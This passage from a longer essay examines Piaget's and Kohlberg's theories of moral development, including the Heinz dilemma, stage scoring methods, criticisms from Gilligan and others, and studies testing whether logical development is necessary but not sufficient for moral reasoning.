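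Piaget argued that cooperation with equals frees a child. When two children quarrel over marbles, neither can command the other, so each has to consider the other's point of view. This leads to mutual respect and a wish to treat others as one would like to be treated. A parent cannot produce the same result by giving fair orders, because justice depends on free consent and even a fair order teaches obedience. Parents can help only to the extent that they treat the child as an equal.

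Children's ideas of justice followed a similar path. Up to seven or eight, they thought whatever adults prescribed was just. More than three-quarters of those under eight also believed that nature punishes wrongdoing. From about eight to eleven, they put equality first. Children of six and seven called hitting back "naughty", though they did it all the time, while ten-year-olds considered it fair. From eleven or twelve, they began to allow for circumstances, for example by favouring younger children. Some also came to prefer forgiveness to revenge, and one boy of ten explained that there is no end to revenge.

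Piaget gave reason an important but partial role in moral development. He thought that reason tends towards equality as it becomes more refined, much as it tends towards logical consistency, but he said this does not explain what causes a child to value equality. Babies show jealousy and a readiness to share at around one year old, and Piaget called such reactions necessary but not sufficient for a sense of justice. The rest comes from years of living with other children. A bright child who only ever met adults giving orders would presumably never develop a sense of justice, so Piaget's account does not support the sufficiency thesis.

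### Heinz and the six stages

Piaget doubted that his two moralities formed definite stages, and he saw traces of both in adults. Kohlberg went further. He expected moral reasoning to keep developing through adolescence, because the changes Piaget described mostly happen between ages 10 and 12, when formal operations are only beginning. For his doctoral thesis, finished in 1958, he interviewed boys aged 10, 13 and 16 in Chicago. Crain gives their number as 72, while Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, give it as 84.

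His best-known dilemma concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her. It costs him $200 to make, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only about half that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Should he have done it?

Kohlberg sorted the answers into six moral stages in three levels. At the preconventional level (Stages 1 and 2), people do not yet speak as members of a society. At the conventional level (Stages 3 and 4), they do, and at the postconventional level (Stages 5 and 6), they judge their society's laws and customs by general principles. The reasons below follow Crain's examples. The Stage 6 reason is Kohlberg's own idea of how a person at that stage would argue.

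| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason about Heinz | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities allow it and do not punish it | Stealing is bad, because you get punished | Wrong |
| 2. Individual interests and exchange | It serves one's interests or is a fair deal | He may need his wife to look after the children | Right |
| 3. Good relationships | It shows good motives towards people close to one | He was a good man for wanting to save her | Right |
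| 4. Social order | It upholds the laws that hold society together | If everyone with a good motive stole, there would be chaos | Wrong |
| 5. Social contract and rights | It respects rights that any good society would protect | Life matters more than property, even a stranger's life | Right |
| 6. Universal principles | Everyone affected could accept it as fair | The druggist would agree if he didn't know whether he would turn out to be the wife | Right |

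People at four of these stages approve of the theft, for reasons that have little in common. People at the same stage can also disagree about it. One Stage 1 child may defend Heinz by saying that he asked first and didn't take anything big, so he won't be punished. Another may condemn him because stealing is against the law, and a Stage 4 adult may give the same reason. When the interviewer asks why that matters, the child talks about jail, and the adult explains what laws do for society.

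The same phrase can belong to different stages. People at Stage 4 often mention a right to life, but they base it on the authority of their group or its scriptures. Presumably they would put property first if their religion did. People at Stage 5 try to work out what any society ought to protect. Similarly, a child at Stage 1 sees punishment as proof that the act was wrong, while someone at Stage 2 sees it only as a risk. If Daniel defended his fraud by saying that nobody would find out, Kohlberg would probably score the defence at Stage 2.

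The Stage 4 question, "What if everybody did that?", sounds like Kant's test of a maxim, but people at this stage ask it because they worry about disorder. It therefore gives them no reason to object to an orderly society that treats some of its members badly. Stage 6 is much closer to Kant. Kohlberg took its method from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know which position in society they would occupy.

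### The interview and the questionnaire

In the Moral Judgment Interview, the interviewer presents several dilemmas and presses for reasons, asking, for example, whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug and what sentence the judge should give him. A scorer then compares each piece of reasoning with the entries in a manual by Anne Colby and Kohlberg. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) count more than 500 of these entries, which Kohlberg called criterion judgments. Each entry specifies the person's choice, the issue the reason concerns (such as life or law), the kind of consideration (such as reward or fairness) and the stage of the reasoning. Recording the content separately from the stage makes the scorer less likely to mistake an unusual opinion for an advanced way of thinking.

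The overall score is an average of the stages a person used, weighted by how often each appeared. Someone who reasoned at Stage 3 a quarter of the time and at Stage 4 the rest would score 3.75, which researchers usually write as 375. Such mixtures are common. Crain reports that, across nine dilemmas, people reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time and at other stages the rest. He considers this fairly consistent.

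The psychologist James Rest designed the Defining Issues Test, or DIT, as a quicker alternative. It presents a dilemma with a list of ready-made considerations. People rate the importance of each and then rank the four that matter most. The traditional score, the P index, measures how far they favour postconventional considerations. A postconventional consideration earns four points if ranked first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth. Someone whose first and third choices were postconventional would get six of the ten points, or 60%, on that dilemma. A later index, N2, also accounts for how firmly people reject lower-stage considerations.

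The interview requires people to produce reasons, whereas the DIT only requires them to recognise good ones. This gives inarticulate people a better chance on the DIT, since they may recognise a good argument that they couldn't have put into words. But they may also choose a statement because it sounds impressive. People usually show more postconventional reasoning on the DIT than in the interview, so estimates of how many people reason that way depend partly on the test.

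### How a person moves up a stage

Kohlberg believed that people construct each stage for themselves when they meet a case that their present reasoning cannot handle. In Crain's example, a young man says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it. A woman replies that Nazi Germany was well organised too. His principle now conflicts with a case, and thinking it through may move him a little towards Stage 5. Kohlberg denied that the stages unfold from a genetic plan. He also denied that adults teach them, since it is hard to imagine parents teaching six ways of reasoning in the right order.

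Boom and colleagues, drawing on Piaget, describe one way people can find the conflict in their own thinking. A person at Stage 3 is guided by the expectations of her family and friends. She may realise that everyone else is guided by their own family and friends. Loyalty cannot settle a dispute between these groups, so she needs something like a system of law that covers them all, which is the Stage 4 point of view.

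Many such conflicts come from perspective-taking, which means working out how a situation looks to others and coordinating their viewpoints. At Stage 1 a child assumes that the authorities' view is the only one. At Stage 2 she knows that people want different things and can strike bargains. At Stage 3 she can look at a relationship as a third person would, and at Stage 4 she can do this for a whole society. Kohlberg used this idea to explain why adults in isolated villages rarely went beyond Stage 3. Care and loyalty work well among people who know one another, so villagers have little reason to notice their limits. A young person who moves to a city of strangers discovers those limits quickly.

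Other people's arguments can also create conflict, and Kohlberg thought they worked best when they were one stage above the listener's own. Elliot Turiel tested this in 1966 by having adults give boys arguments one stage below, one stage above or two stages above the boys' own reasoning. Arguments one stage above had the most effect, though it was slight. Kohlberg could explain the small effect by saying that the boys had mostly listened, when they needed to argue.

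Rest gave adolescents arguments from different stages and asked for their opinions. They understood the lower-stage arguments but disliked them, and they preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. Boom and colleagues review several experiments of this kind, in which people could accurately paraphrase reasoning no more than one stage above their own. This fits Kohlberg's choice of "one stage higher". But if people don't have a stage's way of thinking until they reach that stage, their ability to paraphrase the next one is puzzling. Perhaps those who managed it were already moving to the next stage.

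Higher-stage arguments may also appeal because they use longer words and more complex sentences. Boom and colleagues reduced this problem by making the statements in each set roughly equal in length and checking that complexity did not rise with stage. They asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort nine statements from the most simplistic to the wisest. On average, the Dutch students reproduced Kohlberg's order up to Stage 4 and the Russians up to Stage 3. Beyond those points, neither group reliably ranked higher stages above lower ones. Individuals also varied widely, and only two of the 749 participants gave the same ranking for all three sets of statements.

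Studies of the DIT are divided on the same question. A 1978 analysis supported the order of the stages. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated it with 234 people, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear order. The claim that people recognise each stage as better than the last therefore has reasonable support for the early stages and little for Stage 5.

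Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, tried to produce the conflict in classrooms. In one story he used, a Mr Jones needs to get his badly injured son to hospital. A stranger refuses to lend him a car because he has an appointment, so Mr Jones takes the car by force. One pupil said the stranger could be charged with murder if the boy died. Another pointed out that the stranger had broken no law. The first pupil accepted this but still felt the stranger had done something wrong, though he couldn't say what. Blatt eventually told him that the refusal was morally wrong but not legally wrong. Crain thinks Blatt should have let the pupil work this out for himself.

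After 12 weekly discussions, over half of Blatt's sixth-graders had moved up a full stage. Later studies found smaller gains, usually a third of a stage or less, but these were still larger than in control groups that had no discussions. So discussion seems to cause some change. It is harder to say whether conflict causes it, because Blatt also encouraged arguments one stage above the class's level, and pupils may have learned to imitate them. He found that the most interested pupils gained the most, as Kohlberg would expect, but interested pupils probably learn more from any lesson.

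Kohlberg later stopped relying on argument alone. He and his colleagues set up a democratic group within a high school and encouraged the students to think of themselves as a community. At first the students treated a theft as the victim's bad luck. A year later they regarded it as a breach of trust that concerned them all, a move from Stage 2 to Stage 3. Some of Kohlberg's associates worried that this was indoctrination. Snarey and Samuelson report that Kohlberg had come to accept that teachers may advocate values, as long as students share in making the rules.

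### Twenty years of interviews

To show that people pass through the stages in order, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly, because comparing children of different ages cannot show how any one child changes. In the first two studies of this kind, published in 1969 and 1973, most of the teenagers stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some seemed to skip a stage and others went backwards, which conflicted with Kohlberg's theory. Kohlberg decided that his scoring gave too much weight to what people said and too little to how they reasoned, and he revised it.

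Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published the main test of the new system in 1983. They studied boys from the original Chicago sample, whom Kohlberg had reinterviewed every three or four years for 20 years. They developed the new manual using interviews with seven boys and then applied it to 51 others. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and only about 6% showed signs of going backwards. Four other longitudinal studies gave similar results, with up to 15% going backwards in two of them.

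Kohlberg changed his measure after getting results he disliked, which is a fair reason for suspicion. His team partly answered this worry by testing the new scoring manual on boys whose answers had not been used to develop it, and the new rules still allowed a boy to be scored as skipping a stage. But all the boys were American and came from the same original sample, so the other longitudinal studies matter more than their number suggests. We would also expect an imperfect test to show small reversals even if nobody really went backwards.

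The new scoring made the higher stages harder to reach. Stage 4 had been dominant by age 16 under the old system, but under the new one it did not become dominant until the men were in their twenties and thirties. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a graph based on the 1983 data, shows Stages 1 and 2 falling sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then falling, and Stage 4 increasing steadily. Stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties, and only a small minority ever used it much.

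Stage 6 was dropped from the manual because researchers had not found people who consistently reasoned that way, and Kohlberg concluded that his dilemmas could not distinguish it from Stage 5. He still regarded it as a "theoretical stage" but scored all postconventional answers as Stage 5. Kohlberg therefore had the least evidence for the stage that most resembles Kant's and Korsgaard's arguments, which is awkward for the idea that ordinary people already follow something like those arguments when they deliberate.

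### Objections about gender, culture and Kant

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scale undervalues a way of thinking more common among women. Kohlberg built his stages from interviews with boys, and the stages describe a growing concern with rights and fairness. Gilligan heard many women approach moral problems by asking who would be hurt and how to preserve relationships. Eleven-year-old Amy, for example, thought that Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die, and should talk things over with the druggist. Such answers tend to score at Stage 3 on Kohlberg's scale, so a mature woman might receive the same score as a young teenager.

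If the scale were biased in this way, women should score lower than men. Lawrence Walker reviewed the studies in 1984 and found no significant difference between the sexes in the great majority of samples. Where men scored higher, they often had more education or better jobs. Kitchener, King and colleagues, in *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults*, gave the DIT to 61 people in 1977 and again in 1979. The women scored higher than the men, and verbal ability accounted for the difference.

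Walker's review answers the charge that the test marks women down, but not Gilligan's other point, that concern for particular people is a part of morality that the scale hardly measures in men or women. Kitchener's result raises a separate problem, because if verbal ability lifts scores on a moral test, a correlation between those scores and scores on reasoning tests may partly reflect that ability.

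Critics who call Kohlberg's scale culturally biased point to the results in isolated villages. Educated city-dwellers score highest, and this may only reflect the way they talk. Kohlberg replied that cultures teach different beliefs, but that people everywhere go through the same sequence of stages in how they reason about them. For example, one child may learn that fighting is wrong and another that it is fine when someone insults you, but at Stage 1 both will defend their belief by talking about punishment.

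John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies in 27 countries largely supported the sequence. The first four stages appeared in nearly every culture, and some postconventional reasoning appeared in all complex societies with elaborate education systems, including India, Japan and Taiwan. In 2007 Gibbs and colleagues, including Snarey, examined 75 further studies from 23 countries that used a shorter test in which people also write their own reasons. They also found broadly the same early development across cultures. But Snarey and Samuelson add that people outside the Western tradition use genuine ethical principles that Kohlberg's manual leaves out, so a scorer using the manual could mistake an unfamiliar principle for loyalty to custom. The critics seem right about the highest stages, though not about the order of the lower ones.

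A third group of critics objects to the philosophy behind the scale. In 1983 Kohlberg and two colleagues listed the assumptions about morality that psychologists must accept to use his stages. Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, argue that several of these come straight from Kant, such as the assumption that moral judgements rest on universal principles. Kohlberg also assumed that justice comes first, which leaves out questions that other traditions consider central. Aristotle thought morality was about living well, and on his view being honest with oneself is a moral achievement, but Kohlberg's dilemmas are all about conflicts between people.

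Kohlberg's research also annoyed many philosophers because it appeared to confirm Kant's ethics and refute its rivals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He added to the irritation with an essay in whose title he promised to commit the "naturalistic fallacy", the mistake of deriving values from facts, and get away with it.

Kohlberg defended his approach by arguing that a psychologist must start with some idea of what counts as moral, and that justice is the best starting point. People disagree about what makes a life good, but he thought all rational agents could agree on fair procedures for settling their conflicts. Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to prove something similar, and their critics would reject Kohlberg's assumption for the same reasons. If he defines the highest stage in Kantian terms, he cannot cite the few people who reach it as evidence that better reasoning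 leads to Kantian conclusions. The order of the earlier stages is less open to this objection because the interviews could have contradicted it. Kohlberg's assumptions did not guarantee that children would talk about punishment before fair exchange, or about good motives before the needs of society.

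## Kohlberg's claim that logical development is necessary but not enough

Kohlberg thought that children cannot reason about right and wrong like adults partly because their general reasoning is not yet developed enough. In a 1976 paper quoted in *Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Reasoning*, he wrote that a person's logical stage "puts a certain ceiling on the moral stage he can attain". Reaching a logical stage does not guarantee that a person will reach the highest moral stage it allows, and many people stay well below it.

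Kohlberg had said much the same in a 1971 paper with Gilligan. Von Staats (1977), in *Teaching Virtue*, quotes their conclusion that reaching the logical stage is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for reaching the moral stage. In one study they cited as evidence, 60% of the participants had reached formal operations, but only 10% clearly reasoned from principle, as people do at the postconventional level. Everyone in that 10% had reached formal operations, so only one formal reasoner in six was clearly postconventional. Kohlberg and Gilligan remark that even a theoretical physicist may not reason at that level.

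The figures for the whole population are less certain. Von Staats says about half of American adults reach formal operations. In a table she compiled from Kohlberg's work, about one adult in five is at Stage 5, twice the share in the study. All these estimates predate the stricter scoring manual of 1983, so they probably understate the gap between logical and moral development.

### The logic behind each stage

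Kohlberg paired each moral stage from the second to the fifth with a level of logical development. Czyżowska's (2013) Polish article on cognitive development and moral reasoning, *O związkach między rozwojem poznawczym i rozumowaniem moralnym*, explains what each moral stage is supposed to draw from the level paired with it.

| Logical stage | Moral stage it makes possible | Logical step the moral stage uses |
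|---|---|---|
| Concrete operations | Stage 2 (exchange) | Reversing an action in thought |
| Beginning formal operations | Stage 3 (good relationships) | Coordinating two kinds of reversal |
| Early formal operations | Stage 4 (social order) | Working out how the parts of a system affect one another |
| Consolidated formal operations | Stage 5 (social contract and rights) | Going through all the possibilities systematically |

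Children who have not reached concrete operations reason at Stage 1. They may judge a lie to be worse the more improbable it is. For example, they may think it worse to falsely claim to have seen a dog as big as a cow than to falsely claim a good mark at school, although only the second lie is likely to fool anyone.

With concrete operations, a child can imagine pouring the juice back into the first glass. She can also look at a situation from several sides and understands that other people have wishes of their own. Czyżowska links this reversibility to simple exchange. If you lend me your bike and I help you with your homework, my favour makes up for yours.

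The next level, the beginning of formal operations, can be explained with a pair of scales. If someone puts a weight on the left side, you can restore the balance by taking it off, which Piaget called inversion, or by putting an equal weight on the right, which he called reciprocity. A younger child can do either, but a child at this level understands in general how the two are related, without needing the scales in front of her. This is supposed to make mutual expectations possible. Clara knows that her client trusts her, the client knows that Clara knows this, and each can consider both points of view together. Loyalty and trust, the main concerns of Stage 3, depend on such expectations. The two tasks are only analogous, however. Both require a person to keep two things in mind and see how they fit together, but it doesn't follow that someone who can do this with weights can do it with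 people.

The connection is closer at Stage 4. Early formal operations let a person consider how the parts of a system might be related and what would happen if one changed. Clara can then see that lenders, investors and tax inspectors all rely on honest accounts. She can object to false accounts even when she cannot point to anyone they have hurt.

One of Piaget's experiments shows what consolidated formal operations add. He gave children several colourless liquids and asked them to find the mixture that turned yellow. Younger children tried a few mixtures at random, while the most advanced adolescents went through every combination. A person who can do this can also see her country's laws as one of many possible arrangements, and ask which arrangement everybody could accept. Kohlberg and Gilligan described the change as coming to see "the given as only a subset of the possible", and considered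 it a precondition for reasoning from principle.

Kohlberg's group adjusted the pairings over time. Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder had divided formal operations into an early and a consolidated level, and Anne Colby and Kohlberg later proposed the beginning level that Stage 3 requires. The 1971 paper paired Stage 1 with the first part of concrete operations, when children learn to sort things into classes. Von Staats explains this pairing by arguing that a child cannot follow a rule without recognising that an act is of the kind the rule forbids. Czyżowska, however, associates Stage 1 with the thinking that comes before concrete operations.

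Each moral stage also requires the one before it. A 17-year-old who has mastered formal operations but reasons at Stage 2 cannot move straight to Stage 5. She has to go through Stages 3 and 4 first, even though her logic has been good enough for both for years.

### From logic to action

Kohlberg described a sequence that starts with logical stage and moves through perspective-taking and moral stage to action. Each step is necessary for the next but does not guarantee it.

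Kohlberg relied on Robert Selman, a psychologist who worked with him at Harvard, for perspective-taking. Selman told children about Holly, an eight-year-old who has promised her father not to climb trees. A friend's kitten is stuck in a tree, and only Holly can climb well enough to reach it. Selman asked the children what Holly and her father would each think, and sorted their answers into levels. The ages below are approximate.

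| Level | Age | What the child understands |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Egocentric | 3 to 6 | Assumes that others feel as the child does: Holly's father will be pleased, because kittens are nice |
| 1. Subjective | 6 to 8 | People may see things differently because they know different things: he will be angry unless he hears about the kitten |
| 2. Self-reflective | 8 to 10 | People can look at themselves through someone else's eyes: Holly can guess what he will think of her reasons |
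| 3. Mutual | 10 to 12 | An onlooker can consider both points of view at once, and Holly and her father can do so too |
| 4. Societal | 12 and over | People can compare their views with one that their whole society could share |

In Kohlberg's scheme, a person needs Level 2 for moral Stage 2, Level 3 for Stage 3 and Level 4 for Stage 4. He used Stage 4 as his example. An adolescent first learns to see a set of related things as a system. Next she realises that people understand one another partly through their places in a social system, as a clerk and a judge do. Only then can she treat the good of the whole system as the test of what is right. Finally, she has to act on her judgement when it would be easier not to.

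People can stop at any point along the way. Daniel, the dishonest accountant, is clearly good at logic. He must also be good at perspective-taking, because hiding the money requires working out how the books will look to an auditor. But he uses this skill only to avoid being caught, and his moral reasoning remains at Stage 2. Another accountant might reach Stage 4, sincerely arguing that society depends on honest taxpayers, and still cheat on her own return.

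Kohlberg's point about the last link was that people cannot follow a principle they do not understand. He did not claim that decent conduct requires a high moral stage. A Stage 1 accountant, for example, might return the money because he is afraid of prison. But then the link's necessity has little to do with psychology, since following a principle includes having some grasp of it.

Kohlberg thought morality depends on more than logic. He called it a natural product of a universal human tendency to imagine oneself in other people's positions and of a universal concern for justice. He thought both tendencies need practice, which is why Snarey and Samuelson list role-play and work with other children among the methods of moral education based on Piaget's ideas. He thought moral action also depends on strength of will and the pressures of the situation. Von Staats suggests that emotional experience,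 habit and trust between a person and society may also explain why moral development lags behind logical development, though she presents this as speculation.

These ideas are much vaguer than the pairings. Kohlberg could say which logical level Stage 4 requires, but not how much practice in perspective-taking, or whether a strong concern for justice could make up for too little. His theory therefore explains what limits moral development more precisely than what produces it.

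### Is the ceiling true by definition?

People at Stage 4 judge acts by their effects on society as a system. A scorer would therefore not place someone there who could not think about systems. The limit that logical development sets on moral development might then be true by definition, in which case Kohlberg would not have needed interviews to discover it.

Kohlberg's method makes it reasonable to suspect that his claim that moral development requires logical development is true by definition rather than an empirical finding. Kohlberg and Power (1981), in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, say that philosophers must analyze the concept of moral development before empirical research begins, although the results may lead researchers to revise that analysis. According to Markoulis (1989), in *Postformal and Postconventional Reasoning in Educationally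 Advanced Adults*, Kohlberg and two colleagues also held that Stage 5 is a "hard" stage in Piaget's sense, roughly one with a definite logical structure. If certain logical operations are part of what makes reasoning Stage 5, then research isn't needed to show that everyone who reasons at Stage 5 can perform them.

Kohlberg's defenders can reply that psychologists measure the two abilities separately, testing logic with problems about liquids and pendulums, and moral reasoning with dilemmas such as Heinz and the druggist. No definition guarantees that a person who can think systematically about society can also work out why one pendulum swings faster than another. A trade union organiser might understand very well how wages, laws and strikes affect one another but fail the physics problems. Kohlberg's thesis implies that no such people exist, at least if the tests measure their ability accurately.

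This prediction assumes what Czyżowska calls structural parallelism, the idea that thinking develops in a fundamentally unified way across subjects. Piaget also thought that each change appears first in logical thinking and only later in social and moral thinking. Either claim could be false. People might have separate abilities for dealing with objects and with one another, or they might learn to reason by arguing with other people and only afterwards apply the skill to physical problems, such as those about liquids. In a passage that von Staats quotes, Piaget himself found it hard to say whether seven-year-olds become more reflective because they have learned to cooperate or the other way round.

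The prediction tests Kohlberg's thesis only if his supporters will accept evidence against it. Suppose the organiser gives Stage 4 answers but fails the pendulum test. Kohlberg's supporters could say that the test underestimated her logic, or that she was repeating slogans she had heard at meetings. Either explanation might be correct for her, but if they explain away every such case, the thesis is true by definition again. They could also protect it by adding or moving logical levels until the pairings fit, so researchers need to fix the levels before looking at the moral scores.

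The objection therefore succeeds against part of the thesis. Stage 4 requires some kind of systematic thinking by definition. But the claim that people must first acquire a *general* logical ability, which they can show on physical problems, is about how people develop, and it could turn out to be wrong.

### Does anyone who knows the good choose it?

In *Education for Justice*, an essay in his 1981 collection, Kohlberg defended Plato's view that whoever knows the good chooses it, and he identified the good with justice. Wren (2014), in *Philosophical Moorings*, sums up the idea as "to know it is to choose it". This view shaped Kohlberg's ideas about teaching. He thought teachers should ask questions that lead pupils towards knowledge of justice, and in his early work he dismissed training in good habits as a "bag of virtues", though he later qualified this.

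This sounds like the sufficiency thesis. If people at the top of the scale know what justice is, and knowing it ensures that they choose it, then their reasoning has made them moral, and Daniel's trouble would be a kind of ignorance.

The Platonic claim is nevertheless consistent with the ceiling, because it concerns the step from moral understanding to choice, while the ceiling concerns the earlier step from logic to moral understanding. A physicist whose moral reasoning is at Stage 2 doesn't know the good in Kohlberg's sense, so his selfishness isn't evidence against Plato. Wren reads Kohlberg in much this way, as holding that people must go through a long series of stages before moral knowledge and virtue become one. On this reading, people who know what justice is will choose justly, but logic alone isn't enough to give them that knowledge.

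It is less clear what kind of knowledge this is. Shawver (1979) notes in *Character and Ethics* that Kohlberg said we know the good by "philosophical knowledge or intuition" of its ideal form. Shawver objects that this departs from Piaget, who thought that people construct their understanding by dealing with the world. The objection also affects the claim that logical development sets a ceiling on moral development. If people construct their idea of justice, it makes sense that they need the right logical tools, but if they simply see what justice is, Kohlberg has to explain why they must master formal operations first.

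The Platonic claim conflicts more directly with the end of the chain, where Kohlberg says that people can reason from principle and still fail to act on it. He could reply that "knowing" the good takes more than giving good answers in an interview. Von Staats, who agrees with Plato that knowledge is enough, develops a reply of this kind. She thinks that strength of will depends on strength of conviction, and that people who break their own principles have usually failed to see that the principle applies to their case, often because admitting it would be painful. This is surely true of some people. Daniel may have persuaded himself that taking money from someone who will never miss it isn't really theft. But if we take every wrong act as proof that the person did not truly know the good, nothing could count against the Platonic claim, which then has the same weakness as the claim that a *fully*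 rational Daniel would be honest.

Kohlberg could instead restrict the claim to Stage 6, but it would then apply to almost nobody. Even his heroes Socrates and Martin Luther King are doubtful examples, because Kohlberg and Power doubt that either would have calmly faced death for justice without some religious support for his principles. If Kohlberg and Power are right, knowing what justice requires was not enough even for these two men, unless their faith counts as part of the knowledge. Sonnert and Commons (1994), in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, redefine Stage 6 as a property of discussion between people, so nobody could reach it by reasoning on their own, however well they reasoned.

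A weaker version of the claim fits the chain better. Wren cites the philosopher William Frankena, who argued that people who call an act right imply that they are at least somewhat inclined to do it. This form of motivational internalism allows greed or fear to be stronger than the inclination, so knowing the good no longer guarantees choosing it.

Plato may not have held the view Kohlberg took from him. The dissertation *Socratic Moral Education* argues that Kohlberg misread him by accepting Socrates' questioning in the *Meno* while rejecting the educational programme in the *Republic*. In the *Republic*, future rulers grow up with carefully chosen music, stories and physical training, which form their habits long before they study philosophy. Socrates says that most virtues come from habit and practice. On this view, knowledge leads to right action in people whose upbringing has prepared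 them for it. Kohlberg could have resolved the conflict by adopting this view, but he would have had to give habit a much larger role than his early work allowed.

Kohlberg may not have worried much about the conflict. Rest cites a 1997 analysis by Reed, who found that he was not especially concerned with making his projects consistent. Kohlberg's evidence also fits the chain better than it fits the Platonic claim. Kohlberg and Power report that Socratic teaching clearly improved pupils' moral judgement but had a less clear effect on their conduct.

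### Kohlberg's thesis and the sufficiency thesis compared

The percentages in the 1971 paper fit Kohlberg's thesis better than the sufficiency thesis. In a group of 100 people with those percentages, 40 would not have reached formal operations, and none of those 40 would reason from principle, as Kohlberg predicts. Of the 60 who had reached formal operations, only 10 would reason from principle. The other 50 would be counterexamples to the sufficiency thesis if "rational" means capable of formal operations and "moral" means reasoning at the postconventional level.

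| | Precondition thesis | Sufficiency thesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of reason** | Logical stage | Anything from instrumental rationality to responsiveness to reasons, depending on the defender |
| **Result** | A moral stage, which is a way of judging | Becoming moral, which usually includes how one acts |
| **People with weak logic** | Cannot reach the higher moral stages | Might become moral in some other way |
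| **People with strong logic** | May remain at a low moral stage | Will become moral, if strong logic is what "rational" means |
| **Why Daniel cheats** | His moral reasoning has not kept up with his logic | He is less rational than he seems |
| **What else it takes** | Perspective-taking and social experience, and strength of will for action | Nothing beyond normal conditions |

Defenders of the sufficiency thesis can avoid the 50 counterexamples by saying that rationality is more than formal operations. If they mean that it includes responsiveness to moral reasons, Kohlberg need not disagree, because he claims only that *logic* is not enough. But they then have to explain how people acquire this responsiveness, and Kohlberg would say that it takes, among other things, a good deal of experience with other people.

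The theses also support different inferences. If Kohlberg is right, we can infer from Clara's Stage 5 reasoning that she is capable of formal operations, but we cannot infer anything about Daniel's honesty from his skill with figures. The sufficiency thesis would let us infer good character from developed rational capacities. On Kohlberg's account, that inference can fail because a good logician may be poor at perspective-taking, take other people's perspectives without caring about fairness, or judge fairly but act badly. His Platonic claim, if true, would rule out only the last of these possibilities.

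## Tests of whether logical development comes first

If Kohlberg is right, researchers who test the same people on logic and moral reasoning should find many who are good at logic but at a low moral stage, and nobody at a high moral stage without the logic it requires. Psychologists looked for this pattern throughout the 1970s. They also tried to move people up a moral stage, to see whether this worked only for those who already had the logic the next stage requires.

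### Testing both abilities at once

People with more advanced logic tend to reason at higher moral stages. Kohlberg would expect this, but it would also happen if arguing about right and wrong improved people's logic. According to Czyżowska, Lee C. Lee studied both abilities in 1971 and showed that they are linked, but could not tell whether one is necessary for the other.

In 1974, Carol Tomlinson-Keasey and Charles Blake Keasey examined which ability appears first and concluded that people need formal operations before they can reason postconventionally. They also found a lag between the two, which followers of Piaget call a *décalage*. A girl who can work through every combination of liquids in Piaget's experiment may take years to think as systematically about her country's laws. The lag fits Kohlberg's thesis, but it doesn't show that the later ability depends on the earlier one, because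 one ability can appear before another without being necessary for it.

The gap between logical and moral development seems to widen in adolescence. Rowe, in *Ego Identity Status, Formal Operations, and Moral Development*, a master's thesis from around 1980, reviewed four studies from the early 1970s, all of which found a strong link between logic and moral reasoning. The two matched more closely in children at the concrete operations stage than in adolescents acquiring formal operations. This is a difficulty for the sufficiency thesis, because if better logic were enough to improve moral reasoning, the large logical gains of adolescence should bring moral gains of about the same size.

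Czyżowska cites two Polish studies that also support Kohlberg, one of them her own. In her research on adults, logical ability mattered for reasoning about justice and also for reasoning about care and responsibility, which Gilligan thought Kohlberg had neglected. If other researchers confirm this, critics will find it harder to argue that the link with logic comes only from Kohlberg's preference for justice. Czyżowska says the question needs more work.

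Her review mentions no results that went against Kohlberg, but some of the people who tested his thesis disputed it. Norma Haan, who had earlier worked with him on the same question, did so in a 1982 paper with two colleagues. The evidence is therefore less one-sided than the review suggests.

### A study of 26 adults

For his own study, Rowe recruited 20 men and 6 women aged 18 to 26, all students or staff at a university, through posters offering hourly pay. Each participant tried two of Piaget's problems, one about balancing a beam and the other about mixing coloured liquids, and explained their thinking aloud. An experimenter who had no other part in the project placed each participant at one of five levels, from concrete operations to full formal operations. The participants also took Kohlberg's interview, and two people scored 28 answers from each of them.

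Rowe predicted that everyone who reasoned postconventionally would have at least early formal operations, and he found no exceptions. The percentages and significance tests in his thesis imply roughly the following counts, some of which could be off by one.

| | Not postconventional | Postconventional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below formal operations** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Early formal operations or higher** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
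| **Total** | 21 | 5 | 26 |

The table gives good evidence that formal operations are not sufficient for postconventional reasoning. About 15 of the 20 people with formal operations did not reason postconventionally, which is far too many to explain by scoring mistakes.

The evidence that formal operations are necessary is much weaker. Only six people lacked them, and only five reasoned postconventionally. All five were among the 20 formal reasoners, but this would happen about one time in four if the two abilities were unrelated. With four times as many people in the same proportions, it would happen less than one time in 300. Rowe acknowledged that a theory of this kind rules out a certain sort of person, and that failing to find one does not prove the theory.

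The cell is also empty only because Rowe required just early formal operations, whereas Kohlberg's pairings require consolidated formal operations for Stage 5. Only three of the 26 participants had reached full formal operations, so if five people reasoned postconventionally, at least two did so without the logic that Kohlberg thought they needed. Rowe's results therefore fit a loose version of the precondition thesis but seem to contradict the exact pairing.

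Kohlberg's supporters could reply that two tasks about beams and liquids may underestimate a person's logic, or that the interview scores were too generous. The second reply is somewhat persuasive, because Rowe used scoring rules from 1975 and placed two people at Stage 6, which Kohlberg's group later dropped from the manual. Under the stricter rules of 1983, some of the five might have counted as conventional reasoners. But that would also leave fewer postconventional people to support the claim that formal operations are necessary.

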